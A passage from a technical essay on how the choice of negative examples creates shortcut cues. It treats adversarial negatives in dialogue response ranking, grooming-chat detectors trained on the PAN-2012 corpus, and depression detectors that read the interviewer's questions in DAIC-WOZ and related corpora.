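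Reliance on topic matters most in response selection, because the search that finds the candidates uses the context and most of them are therefore already on topic. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) classified the errors that remain among such candidates and in generated replies. These errors include wrong times, contradictions and lines that belong to the other speaker. For example, a promise to pay extra for overtime is on topic after the question "What starting salary would you expect here?", but it should come from the employer, who asked the question.

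The harm is less clear for evaluation. Sai and colleagues collected human ratings of replies that five chat systems gave to 100 contexts. When DEB was trained on random negatives, its scores had a correlation of 0.44 with these ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for RUBER-Large was 0.27. A model that accepts most adversarial replies can still help judge real systems, perhaps because those systems often gave off-topic replies.

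### How hard negatives introduce a new cue

RUBER-Large had the opposite problem when all its negatives from DailyDialog++ were adversarial. It scored 90.5% on the adversarial test, so it must have accepted at least 81% of the good replies. Given that, its score of 64.0% on the random test means it accepted at least 53% of the replies from unrelated conversations, despite its earlier training on Reddit.

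The ratio of the two distributions may explain this. The annotators had to use words from the context in their wrong replies, whereas good replies often contain none. "Start your timer, here we go", for example, repeats no word from the push-up conversation. Overlap with the context therefore counts against a reply, and a random reply with no overlap looks good. This explanation is likely but untested, because Sai and colleagues did not vary the overlap alone. DEB lost only two points on the random test, possibly because it had been trained on far more random negatives from Reddit.

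A model trained on both kinds of negative can't identify good replies simply by high or low word overlap with the context, since some wrong replies share many words with it and others share almost none. The model could still learn that good replies have moderate overlap. DEB did best with the mixture on both tests, while RUBER-Large trained on the mixture scored a few points lower on each test than the version specialised for that test.

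Adversarial and good replies may also differ in ways unrelated to the context. Adversarial replies average 13.8 words and good ones 10.1, and forcing particular words into a sentence may make it sound less natural. A reply-only baseline would measure how well length and style separate the two classes, as similar baselines have done for inference datasets such as MNLI. Sai and colleagues did not report one, so it is unclear how much of DEB's 92.7% depends on the fit between reply and context. Ordinary random negatives mostly avoid this problem because both classes come from the same pool of replies.

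### Wrong replies that are right

A random reply sometimes fits the conversation. When annotators checked 500 of the random negatives for DailyDialog++, they confirmed 95% as irrelevant, which leaves about 25 that may have been acceptable. The researchers had already avoided short replies that could suit any context, so the share of acceptable replies would probably be higher without that filter.

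Searching for harder negatives makes such accidents more common, because a search for plausible replies also finds correct ones.

Penha and Hauff (2022), in *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues*, measured this on three collections of technical or informational conversations: MANtIS, from Stack Exchange; MSDialog, from a Microsoft support forum; and a set of chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The model had to find the true reply among all the replies in the collection. It was a bi-encoder, which turns the context and each reply into separate lists of numbers and ranks the replies by how well their numbers match the context's.

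The researchers trained it with random negatives, with the top results of a keyword search, and with the top results of a bi-encoder that had not yet been trained on the collection. They also checked ten negatives by hand for each of three contexts per collection. The table shows the share of test contexts for which the true reply ranked in the top ten and, in brackets, the number of mislabelled negatives among the 30 checked.

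| Collection | Random negatives | Keyword search | Bi-encoder search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANtIS | 30.7% (0) | 27.1% (0) | 14.6% (11) |
| MSDialog | 38.7% (0) | 31.6% (4) | 30.6% (4) |
| Ubuntu | 12.8% (0) | 8.7% (2) | 5.1% (15) |

Of the 90 negatives checked for each method, 30 from the bi-encoder were in fact acceptable replies, compared with 6 from the keyword search and none of the random ones. In one Ubuntu chat, for example, someone thought that a new version called Dapper was coming out that night, and the bi-encoder chose as a negative a warning that it might be delayed.

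Penha and Hauff trained the model with ten negatives per context. If a third of those negatives are good replies, then for every good reply labelled correctly, about 3.3 are labelled wrongly. A classifier that minimised log loss would give good replies an average probability of only 0.23. They used a ranking loss, so this calculation is not exact, but the mislabelled replies still train the model to score good replies lower.

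Mislabelling does not explain every drop in the table. On MANtIS, the keyword search produced no mislabelled negatives in the sample, yet it gave worse results than random sampling. The sample had only nine contexts in all.

A simple remedy supports the explanation for the bi-encoder's negatives. Instead of the ten highest-ranked replies, Penha and Hauff used those ranked 91st to 100th, which are still related to the context but less likely to answer it. The success rate rose to 31.6% on MANtIS and 39.7% on MSDialog, about one point better than with random negatives. On Ubuntu it doubled to 10.7% but stayed below the 12.8% for random sampling. Searching a larger pool, with 17 million replies added from outside sources, also improved results with the bi-encoder's negatives on all three collections, by 3 to 11 points. Removing negatives that merely copied part of the context had no consistent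 effect.

Penha and Hauff later came to a more favourable view of hard negatives. In *Do the Findings of Document and Passage Retrieval Generalize* (2023), they report that hard negatives work better than random ones in dialogue, as was already known for document search.

### Writing wrong replies automatically

A sampler can only use existing replies, and the most plausible ones are often correct. Other researchers have tried to create hard negatives or alter the training conversations. Whang and colleagues (2021) used several strategies to manipulate the utterances in a conversation so that a model learns more about what makes dialogue coherent.

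They also provided a harsh test, in which one of the wrong candidates is a line copied from the conversation. In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) applied this test to PersonaChat. A model trained on random negatives chose the true reply 81.5% of the time when all the wrong candidates were random, but only 31.6% of the time when they included a copied line. Gupta and colleagues had run a similar test on the same corpus and found a drop of less than ten points on each of their two ranking measures. The weakness therefore seems to depend heavily on details of the training, such as the number of examples.

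Gupta and colleagues proposed two ways of generating wrong replies. One, called mask-and-fill, takes a sentence related to the context, such as the true reply, and blanks out parts of it. A language model then fills the gaps as if the sentence belonged to another conversation, chosen at random. A guest's reply about enjoying a hotel stay might become one about enjoying a marriage. To avoid producing another good reply, the program bans the original words and makes closely related ones much less likely.

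The other method, Key-sem, gives a language model some keywords from the context, or related words, together with an unrelated conversation. In the paper's example, a question about how long it took someone to get their license leads to the reply "We will bring our license and documents."

In PNEG, Lee and colleagues prompt a much larger model, GPT-3, to write five irrelevant replies that contain keywords from a new context. The prompt includes two example contexts from DailyDialog++ with their human-written adversarial replies. Generating the five replies cost about three cents per context, roughly a tenth of what people would charge.

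Each method supplied five hard negatives per context, which were combined with five random ones and the true reply. BERT was trained to pick the true reply from these eleven candidates and tested on picking it from six. Human judges also classified 500 negatives from each of three methods.

| Source of the hard negatives | True reply chosen, random wrong candidates | True reply chosen, adversarial wrong candidates | Negatives judged to be good replies |
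|---|---|---|---|
| None (random negatives only) | 86.5% | 67.4% | – |
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 85.7% | – |
| Key-sem | 86.4% | 84.2% | – |
| Mask-and-fill | 86.9% | 85.6% | 2.4% |
| PNEG | 86.7% | 93.7% | 4.2% |
| Human annotators | 87.0% | 95.4% | 1.4% |

Models trained on PNEG's negatives did nearly as well on the adversarial test as models trained on human-written ones, even though three times as many of PNEG's negatives were mislabelled. The judges considered 47.4% of the human-written negatives no harder than random ones, so even careful annotators often fail to write a hard negative.

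In PNEG's training data, people wrote the good replies and GPT-3 wrote the hard negatives, so a model could have learned to reject machine-written text by its style. That would not have helped it on the adversarial test, where people wrote all the candidates, so its high score there must come mostly from something else.

But PNEG gave GPT-3 human-written examples to imitate, and the length of its replies had a correlation of 0.34 with the length of those examples. If annotators have habits that make their wrong replies easy to recognize, GPT-3 may have copied those habits. Mask-and-fill and Key-sem do not imitate the annotators' wrong replies, so their gains of about 17 or 18 points are better evidence that the model learned to use more than topic.

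A model that generates negatives also needs clear instructions to write wrong replies. Penha and Hauff took negatives from two chatbots that simply continued the conversation. These gave worse results than random negatives in five of six comparisons, and the gain in the sixth was less than a point. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-3 often wrote acceptable replies when the prompt contained no examples.

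The choice of test also affects which method performs best. Gupta and colleagues compared their models' scores with 1,500 human ratings, mostly of replies that real chat systems had generated or selected. Training on random negatives gave a correlation of 0.30 with the ratings, human-written negatives 0.35 and Key-sem 0.38. Swapping names, pronouns and numbers in true replies did not improve accuracy on the adversarial replies, but it raised the correlation to 0.32. The researchers suggest that real systems make such factual errors more often than the annotators did. They also suspect that people struggle to invent the mistakes that machines make.

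All these correlations are low, and the differences between them are much smaller than the gains on the adversarial test. Most of the improvement on DailyDialog++ evidently does not carry over to replies from real systems.

### Large language models as judges

Developers can now ask a general-purpose language model to judge a reply without training it on any chosen set of wrong replies. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested four such models on the good and adversarial replies in DailyDialog++. They compared these models with a small one (about 66 million parameters) that they had trained on the dataset's good and adversarial replies.

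| Model | Good replies accepted | Adversarial replies rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 91.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 80.4% | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini | 80.6% | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude 3 | 80.8% | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Small trained model | 91.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |

The language models made the opposite error to DEB trained on random negatives. GPT-4 accepted fewer than 3% of the adversarial replies but rejected almost 20% of the good ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute these rejections to the variety of good replies that a context allows. The threshold may also have been too strict. Their scoring prompt asks about engagement and grounding in facts as well as coherence, so a dull but fitting reply could lose marks. An AUC, unlike accuracy at a single threshold, could distinguish strictness from poor judgement.

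The small model's lead of about two points is also less impressive because it was trained on wrong replies written to the same instructions as those in the test. The language models had no such training, although they may have seen parts of DailyDialog++, which has been public since 2020. All four language models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

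## Grooming detectors trained on chats from different websites

In grooming, an adult gains a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually. Researchers have tried to detect it automatically in chats since at least 2007, but they can rarely obtain real examples because of privacy and criminal law. Most published detectors were therefore trained on positives from one website and negatives from elsewhere, like the scam-chat detector in the earlier example.

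The positive examples come from Perverted Justice, an American foundation whose adult volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms, so no child took part in the chats. When adults solicited the volunteers sexually, the volunteers helped the police prosecute, and the foundation published its chats with people who were convicted. It ended these operations in 2019.

### The PAN-2012 corpus

In 2012, PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics, challenged researchers to find the predators in a large collection of chats. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) describes how the organisers assembled the collection. The predators' chats came from Perverted Justice. The others came from logs of IRC, a system of chat channels, and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. Some of the Omegle chats are sexual conversations between consenting adults,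 which serve as hard negatives. The organisers removed usernames and email addresses and split each chat into separate conversations wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes.

The training figures below come from *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms* (Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues, 2012), and the test figures come from *Automatically Identifying Online Grooming Chats Using CNN-based Feature Extraction* (Preuß, Bayha and colleagues). Other papers give slightly different totals.

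| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 66,914 | 155,128 |
| Conversations with a predator | 2,015 | 3,737 |
| Authors | 97,671 | 218,702 |
| Predators | 142 | 254 |

The official results on PAN's page for *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) rank 16 teams by F0.5, a score from 0 to 1. Esaú Villatoro-Tello and colleagues won with 0.9346, and the next four teams scored between 0.86 and 0.92. In later work, Cardei and Rebedea (2017) believed that their system, described in *Detecting sexual predators in chats using behavioral features and imbalanced learning*, outperformed all earlier ones, and Vogt and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.98 with BERT on a filtered version of the corpus.

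### One predator among hundreds of authors

F0.5 and F1 combine precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives it flags. F1 weights the two equally, while F0.5 gives more weight to precision. Researchers prefer these scores to accuracy because only one author in 861 in the test set is a predator, and accuracy is nearly meaningless when one class is this much larger than the other (class imbalance).

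If one chat in 1,000 involves a predator, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will raise on average 0.9 correct alarms and 10 false ones per 1,000 chats, so only 8% of its alarms are right. Its accuracy is 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.9% accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm. For half of its alarms to be right, the first detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on class sizes.

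Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2012), who came third in the competition, reported a precision of 93.9% and a recall of 66.9% in *A learning-based approach for the identification of sexual predators in chat logs*. Their detector found 170 predators and raised only 11 false alarms among 218,448 other chat authors, a false-positive rate of about one in 20,000. Either it was extraordinarily good at recognising grooming, or most of the other authors were very easy to rule out. On a site where the false-positive rate was 1%, with the same recall and share of predators, only 7% of its alarms would be right.

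### What separates the sources

IRC, Omegle and Perverted Justice differ in many ways that have nothing to do with grooming. Peersman and colleagues mention that the negatives include chats about gaming and programming, so a technical term is evidence that an author is not a predator. In *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, Lykousas and Patsakis (2020) pointed out that nobody had removed platform-specific cues from the corpus, and suggested that the competition's scores might be too high as a result. They did not remove the cues and retrain a detector, so the effect on the scores remains unconfirmed.

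The predators also differ from other authors in ways that don't depend on the words in their messages. In the training set, 95% of all authors appear in only one conversation, but only 20% of the predators do. Authors who appear in more than one conversation are therefore about 16 times as common among the predators as among the others, which raises the chance that such an author is a predator from one in 688 to about one in 43. This may be because groomers often return to the same child, but it may also reflect how the organisers built the corpus. A volunteer's exchange with one adult could last for weeks, and the 25-minute rule split it into many conversations under the same author's name. Strangers on Omegle meet by chance and usually have no second conversation.

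Parapar and colleagues in effect ran a partial-input baseline on such features. They gave a linear classifier 11 numbers for each author and none of the author's words. The numbers included how many lines the author wrote, how many people they approached, the average time of day, the average number of participants in a conversation, and the share of conversations the author started. In cross-validation on the training set, this classifier found 67% of the predators with a precision of 49%. Flagging authors at random would give a precision of 0.15%.

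Their classifier had an F1 of 5% with single words alone, against 57% with the 11 numbers. The words must contain useful information, because the winning team used only words. The problem was probably in how they trained the word classifier, since adding word-category counts, which scored only 9% alone, raised its F1 to 78%. The best combination, words with the 11 numbers, reached 85%.

The cleaning steps in Preuß and colleagues' study also indicate how far the structure of the chats separates the classes. The researchers discarded conversations with only one participant or more than four, and those in which nobody wrote at least five messages. They also removed blank conversations and pictures made of characters. These rules removed 84% of the non-predators in the test set but only 10% of the predators.

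Length is another cue. Vogt and colleagues built a related corpus, PANC, by cutting complete Perverted Justice chats into segments and combining them with the negatives from PAN-2012. Even after they removed segments with fewer than 6 or more than 150 messages, the grooming segments averaged 64 messages and the others 36. Length varies a lot within each class, so a classifier that used it alone would misclassify many segments, but a model can combine it with other cues.

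These figures don't prove that the structural cues are shortcuts, because a groomer might well write long messages to one person at a time on any website. Every predator in this corpus came from the same site, so the corpus can't be used to distinguish the habits of groomers from those of the site's users in general.

### Different negatives for the same positives

Researchers can test what a detector has learned by keeping the positives and changing the negatives. Bogdanova, Rosso and Solorio (2012), in *On the Impact of Sentiment and Emotion Based Features*, used predators' lines from Perverted Justice as positives and compared two sets of negatives. One set came from the NPS corpus of general chat-room talk. The other came from an archive of consensual sexual chats, which are closer to the positives in topic and, like them, take place between two people.

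They trained a simple probabilistic classifier on several kinds of features. Most were words, short sequences of words, or sequences of two or three characters. The "high-level" features instead measured, for example, the share of words that express fear or anger, refer to family members or arrange a meeting, and how persistently an author returned to the topic of sex. The table gives the average accuracy over five samples of predators.

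| Features | General chat as negatives | Consensual sexual chat as negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 61% | 48% |
| Two-word sequences | 54% | 50% |
| Three-word sequences | 54% | 54% |
| Two-character sequences | 42% | 58% |
| Three-character sequences | 72% | 52% |
| High-level features | 92% | 94% |

Single words and three-character sequences helped somewhat to distinguish predators from general chat but not from sexual chat, as would be expected if they mainly captured the topic. The high-level features remained useful with sexual chat, which suggests that something other than sexual vocabulary distinguishes the predators.

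The scores look like multiples of one fortieth, so each test set probably had only 40 files, and a difference of 10 points could be due to chance. The high-level scores for the five samples are identical in the two comparisons, but the averages differ, so one set of scores was probably copied by mistake. The text also gives 90% for general chat, while the table gives 92%.

Another problem is that one person took part in half of the sexual chats. Bogdanova and colleagues put that person's chats in the training set and kept the others for testing, which sensibly stopped the detector from gaining credit for recognising one individual. But the word-based detectors may have learned that person's style in training and then failed on everyone else. If so, their low scores are weak evidence about topic.

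The high-level features may also have had an unfair advantage. Peersman and colleagues observed that these features were derived partly from Perverted Justice chats, so the experiment may have overestimated how well they would work on other predators. Bogdanova and colleagues also did not report results for each high-level feature separately. The set as a whole still worked when the negative examples changed, but we do not know whether the emotional words, the family words or the emoticons did individually.

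Even if the 94% is right, it comes from a small test set with a far higher proportion of predators than a real chat room. A detector that recognised 94% of predators and 94% of other people would raise about 13,000 false alarms on the PAN-2012 test set, and its F0.5 would be 0.02. Bogdanova and Rosso scored 0.03 in that year's competition, which is close to the calculated score, although their entry may have worked differently from the classifier in the paper.

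Peersman and colleagues changed the negatives in a different way. They trained one detector on individual messages, with roughly equal numbers from predators and from randomly chosen other authors. They trained a second detector on each author's combined messages, including only authors who had used at least one expression from a list of grooming-related expressions. This filter removed about half of the non-predators and left the ones most similar to the predators.

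On held-out authors from the training set, the first detector found 56 of 60 predators and raised 93 false alarms. The second found 49 and raised 7. Harder negatives may explain the improvement in precision, since the second detector had to learn what distinguishes a predator from other people who talk about sex or arrange to meet. But Peersman and colleagues also switched from messages to authors and from equal classes to very unequal ones, and they did not test these changes separately.

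### How much of the score is due to the source?

The volunteers' lines partly control for the website. Almost every predator's conversation includes a volunteer, whose lines come from the same website and have the label "not a predator". Knowing the website therefore doesn't help a detector decide which of the two is the predator. Peersman and colleagues found that their system sometimes flagged both, and suspected that the volunteers had picked up the predators' vocabulary.

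This control is weaker than it may seem, because many of the best systems first looked for suspicious conversations and then decided which participant was the predator. A detector that could recognise Perverted Justice chats would complete the first step without any knowledge of grooming. For the second step, Nick Pendar had shown in 2007 that a classifier using only word sequences could tell predators from volunteers with an F1 of 0.93. A system could in principle come close to the winning score without learning how grooming differs from harmless chat. This calculation doesn't show that any system used this shortcut, and Pendar's longer chats were probably easier to classify than the short pieces in PAN-2012.

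Early detectors must have responded to sexual vocabulary as well as to the source of a chat. According to Lykousas and Patsakis, early attempts to directly recognise predators produced many false alarms on the sexual chats between adults. A detector that only recognised websites would not have made this mistake, because those chats came from the same sources as the other negatives.

BERT's performance on partial segments is harder to interpret. Vogt and colleagues gave their largest model only the first tenth of each segment, measured in characters, and it reached an F1 of 0.79. In PANC, a tenth of an average grooming segment is about 29 words. The model may have relied on a website's conventions, which would be visible in so short a text. It may also have relied on sexual content, because a segment can begin in the middle of a chat, after the predator has already turned to sex. Changing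 the platform cues while keeping the rest of the text the same would help decide between these explanations.

Vogt and colleagues found one cue that their model seems to have used. In two excerpts from grooming chats, it raised an alarm over language that two lovers could also have used. The model had little chance to learn from the negatives that such language can be harmless, because the IRC chats included no intimate conversations and Omegle's users had only just met. They call this a feature that is "discriminative in our datasets but not in reality". Two excerpts are too few to establish how often the model responds to such language, but a detector on a private messaging service would process many couples' chats.

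The positives also underrepresent or leave out some kinds of grooming. Volunteers could not send pictures or appear on a webcam when an offender asked, so offenders who wanted quick results would have moved on, and Lykousas and Patsakis expect the corpus to contain very few of them. Linguists have also found that the volunteers' chats lack the extortion and forceful persuasion that occur in real cases. Better negatives would not make a detector recognise kinds of grooming that the positives lack.

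*A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) tested models that estimate the severity of risk in grooming chats. The models missed cases in which the offender used coded language and nothing sexually explicit. Both the amount of coded language and the models' performance differed between groups of participants, which a companion paper, *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025), identifies as real victims, police officers and volunteer decoys. These results are consistent with models relying on explicit vocabulary, but they do not measure reliance on the website because they only compare grooming chats with each other.

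Because data is scarce, Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach (2026) investigated in *Luring as a Proxy* whether chats from other kinds of manipulation could help train grooming detectors. General-purpose language models need no such training set, but they raise false alarms too. *Not Everything Is Online Grooming* (2024) collected 3,840 answers from six models about conversations between real people, and reports that the models could find grooming in even the most harmless exchanges. PAN-2012 is still used, for example in a recent comparison of older and newer classifiers by Hamm and McKeever.

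### Why resampling leaves the cue in place

The usual response to class imbalance is to resample the training data, either by repeating examples from the small class or by discarding some from the large one. Errors on the small class can also be given more weight. These methods make the classes count more equally, but they do not address the problem of the classes coming from different sources.

In the formula for the ideal detector, class sizes only shift every score by the same amount. If developers randomly discard 99% of the negatives, the log-odds rise by log 100 for every text, but the remaining negatives have the same distribution as before. If 5% of the non-predators appeared in more than one conversation, about 5% of those left still do, and the cue still multiplies the odds by 16. The filter of Peersman and colleagues, by contrast, removes authors based on what they wrote, so it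 changes the distribution of the negatives and therefore the weight of the cues.

Parapar and colleagues were puzzled by a result that this helps to explain. They gave errors on predators extra weight and tried many values. Since there were almost 700 other authors for each predator, they expected the best weight to be above 100. For their best system it was 11, and equal weights worked nearly as well. A weight of about 700 would make the detector behave as though predators were as common as everyone else, which would cause many false alarms and lower the F1. (They used a different loss from the one in the formula, so the correspondence is only approximate.)

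A few counterexamples in the training data do not help much either. Suppose 5,000 grooming chats come from one website and 5,000 harmless chats come from another, except for ten from the grooming site. A model that recognises only the website can reduce its average log loss from 0.693 to 0.007. Learning to identify the ten exceptions could then remove at most 1% of the original loss. Resampling the two classes would not change this much, because about one in 500 harmless chats would still come from the grooming site.

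The developers would have to balance the combinations of label and website to weaken the cue. They could count each of the ten exceptions 500 times, so that harmless chats from the grooming site carried as much weight as grooming chats. But a large network may memorise the ten chats. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied this problem in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), using photographs in which an incidental feature, such as the background, usually matched the label. They gave more weight to the rare photographs in which it did not. Making the networks large enough to fit every training example improved average performance but worsened performance on the rare combinations.

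Discarding photographs from the common combinations worked better for large networks, even though it left less data. Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a network has to memorise. If the shortcut works for thousands of examples and fails for ten, a network can easily fit the data by using the shortcut and memorising the ten exceptions. The shortcut doesn't help when it fails as often as it works.

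Balancing the training data can help, but later studies differ on how reliably. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) found that balancing classes or groups did about as well as more elaborate methods such as Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (Tyler LaBonte and colleagues, 2024) reports that balancing classes by repeating or reweighting examples can lose its benefit as training continues. Balancing them by discarding examples sometimes worked better, depending on how the rare groups were distributed between the classes.

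Even the best of these methods would help little with PAN-2012, because weighting examples cannot make up for missing ones. The corpus contains no harmless conversations from Perverted Justice, only the volunteers' side of the grooming chats.

### Pairs from the same page

Justine Zhang, Jonathan Chang and colleagues chose matched negatives from the start when they built a corpus of Wikipedia discussions for *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018). They tried to predict whether a civil discussion would later turn into a personal attack. The discussions came from talk pages, where editors discuss changes to an article. For each discussion that derailed, the researchers found one on the same talk page that stayed civil, for a total of 1,270 discussions. Both discussions in each pair began politely.

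The detector received only the first two comments of each discussion and had to choose which discussion in each pair would derail. Guessing would be right half the time. Both discussions came from the same website and concerned articles on the same subject, so neither the website nor the subject could help. A model that used single words was right 56.7% of the time. One that used signs of politeness and the ways people opened a discussion reached 61.6%, and people reached 72%.

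These scores are so much lower than those on PAN-2012 partly because of the matching, but also because the detector had to predict something that had not happened yet, whereas a grooming detector usually reads the offence itself. The human score shows that the first two comments often do not contain enough information. Without the matching, however, nobody could tell whether a score of 61.6% reflected the way people talked or the subjects they argued about.

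The scores also measure different things. Accuracy at choosing between two discussions on the same page is equivalent to a within-page AUC, so it does not depend on how common attacks are, and a moderator cannot use it to estimate how many alarms would be false. Matching also prevents the detector from learning that some pages attract more attacks than others, which a moderator with limited time might want to know.

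Building such pairs for grooming would require harmless chats from the places where the grooming occurred. Perverted Justice published its chats with convicted offenders, but not its volunteers' harmless conversations. The companies that run chat services have both grooming and harmless chats in their logs. Vogt and colleagues knew of only one study that used real grooming chats. Those chats came from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children, and the corpus is not public. They mention that YouTube and Microsoft already used automatic detection, but they knew of no published details about how well it worked.

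## Depression detectors that read the interviewer's questions

The two classes in the grooming corpora came from different websites. Depression corpora usually avoid this problem because one project records both depressed and healthy people in the same kind of interview. But the interviewer's half of the transcript can still reveal the participant's label.

### Three collections of interviews

The most widely used corpus is DAIC-WOZ, which has 189 interviews in American English. It belongs to a larger collection that *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014) introduced. The interviewer is Ellie, an animated figure on a screen. A hidden person (the "Wizard of Oz" in the name) picks her lines from a stock of 191, including questions, murmurs such as "uh huh", expressions of sympathy and requests to say more. The participants were veterans and other people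 from the Los Angeles area. The depression labels come from their own answers to the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with scores from 0 to 24, and not from diagnoses. The corpus counts a score of 10 or more as depressed.

*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review of language-based depression detection in which 73 of 131 performance figures came from this corpus or a derivative. One derivative, E-DAIC, extends it to 275 participants and adds interviews in which Ellie runs without a human operator. Only the test set, with 56 interviews, consists entirely of these. The training and development sets mix both kinds, according to *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019). Some papers nevertheless describe E-DAIC's interviewer as fully automatic.

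*The Androids Corpus* (Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli, 2023) describes ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus. Its interview part has 64 participants whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with depression and 52 controls with a similar distribution of age, gender and education. A human interviewer, told to speak as little as possible, asked about everyday life, such as what the participant had done the previous weekend.

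### One model for each speaker

Several developers of depression detectors gave their models Ellie's lines as well as the participant's, reasoning that a question helps a model interpret the answer. These models tended to score higher on DAIC-WOZ than models that used only the participant's words. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the questions themselves revealed who was depressed. They trained one version of a model on the participant's words alone and another on Ellie's alone, giving a partial-input baseline for each speaker. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on all three corpora.

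Both studies used Longformer, a relative of BERT that can process long documents, and a graph network, which connects interviews to the words they contain and does not use word order.

The scores below are macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one with "depressed" as the positive class and one with "control". This prevents a model from scoring well by ignoring the smaller class. The DAIC-WOZ development set has 12 depressed participants and 23 controls, so a model that labeled everyone a control would be right 66% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.40. The ANDROIDS figures are averages over five rounds, with a different fifth of the participants held out in each.

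| Corpus (development data) | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |

In five of the six comparisons, the model did better when it was given none of the participant's words. Burdisso and colleagues also combined their two graph networks, counting a participant as depressed only if both networks did. The combination scored 0.90, which they believed to be the highest result on DAIC-WOZ from text alone.

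### How the questions reveal the answers

The graph network gives every word a probability of belonging to the depressed class, so researchers can see which words count towards that class. Burdisso and colleagues drew heatmaps in which each column was an interview from beginning to end and the colour showed how densely these words occurred. In the participant's version, the words were spread across the whole interview without a clear pattern. In Ellie's version, they were concentrated in narrow bands, mostly after the midpoint, where Ellie asks about past experience with mental health problems. Tests with Longformer confirmed the location, as it scored 0.84 when trained on either all of Ellie's lines or only the second half, but 0.60 when trained on only the first half.

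In one interview, Ellie asked "have you been diagnosed with depression", and the participant answered that it was long ago. She then asked whether the participant still went to therapy, and why not. The network used four questions from this part of the interview and ignored everything else, including the question about the diagnosis. In E-DAIC, the network focused on how participants cope, whether they still go to therapy, and whether they find it useful.

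A depression detector would disregard a question about depression if Ellie asks everyone that question, because it is then equally common in both classes and cancels out of the formula for the ideal detector. Ellie asks a follow-up only after certain answers, so it is more common in the class that gives those answers more often.

Suppose that Ellie asks everyone about a diagnosis, that 70% of the depressed participants and 15% of the controls say yes, and that every yes leads to "how long ago were you diagnosed?" The first question has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the follow-up has one of 0.70/0.15, or 4.7. On a set like the DAIC-WOZ development set, a model that flagged everyone who received the follow-up would have a macro-F1 of about 0.78 while in effect using only the answer to the diagnosis question.

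The participant's own words contain the same answer, but in a form that is harder for a model to use. People say "yes" many times in an interview, and without the question a model cannot tell which "yes" matters. They may also answer "a long time ago" or "when I was ten". Ellie responds to all these answers with the same follow-up sentence. The training interviews contain 232 different words from Ellie and 5,858 from the participants, so her side is much easier to learn from about 100 examples. It is probably the more available cue, in Hermann and colleagues' terms.

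Newer interview programs also choose questions based on earlier answers. The script for the screening agent in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) adds a question about severity after a negative response. If someone describes a change for the worse, the agent asks whether it came gradually or suddenly. The agent's lines alone would therefore show which topics had produced a negative response.

A hidden human operator may reveal even more, because they can react to a participant's voice or face as well as to the words. Ringeval and colleagues warned in 2019 that the operator might steer the conversation towards situations where signs of depression are easier to observe. Ellie's lines would then partly reflect the operator's impression of the participant, and the model would learn to copy that impression. On E-DAIC's test set, where Ellie had no operator, Longformer still scored higher with her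 words (0.56) than with the participant's (0.40). So the effect does not seem to need an operator during the interview, although the model was trained partly on interviews with one.

### What 35 and 47 interviews can show

Most of the differences in the table are small. The published F1 scores for the two classes are precise enough to recover the number of errors. On the DAIC-WOZ development set, the graph network made five errors with the participant's words and four with Ellie's. Each version missed one depressed participant, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.88 comes from one misclassified control. Longformer's scores of 0.71 and 0.73 correspond to nine and eight errors, again a difference of one interview.

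With 31 of 35 interviews right, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of the better graph network runs from about 74% to 95%. Macro-F1 is just as uncertain. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) estimated intervals for their own models in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* by repeatedly resampling the participants. A model that used the participant's words scored 0.69 on 33 development interviews, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.83, and 0.63 on 45 test interviews, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.77. (They had excluded ten interviews with known data problems.)

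The development scores are also too high, because the researchers used the same interviews to choose the models' settings. Burdisso and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each model, and Watawana and colleagues kept the configuration with the best development score. The graph network's score with the participant's words fell from 0.85 on the development set to 0.59 on the DAIC-WOZ test set, and its score with Ellie's words fell from 0.88 to 0.62. Ellie's words still gave the higher score, by the same small margin of 0.03.

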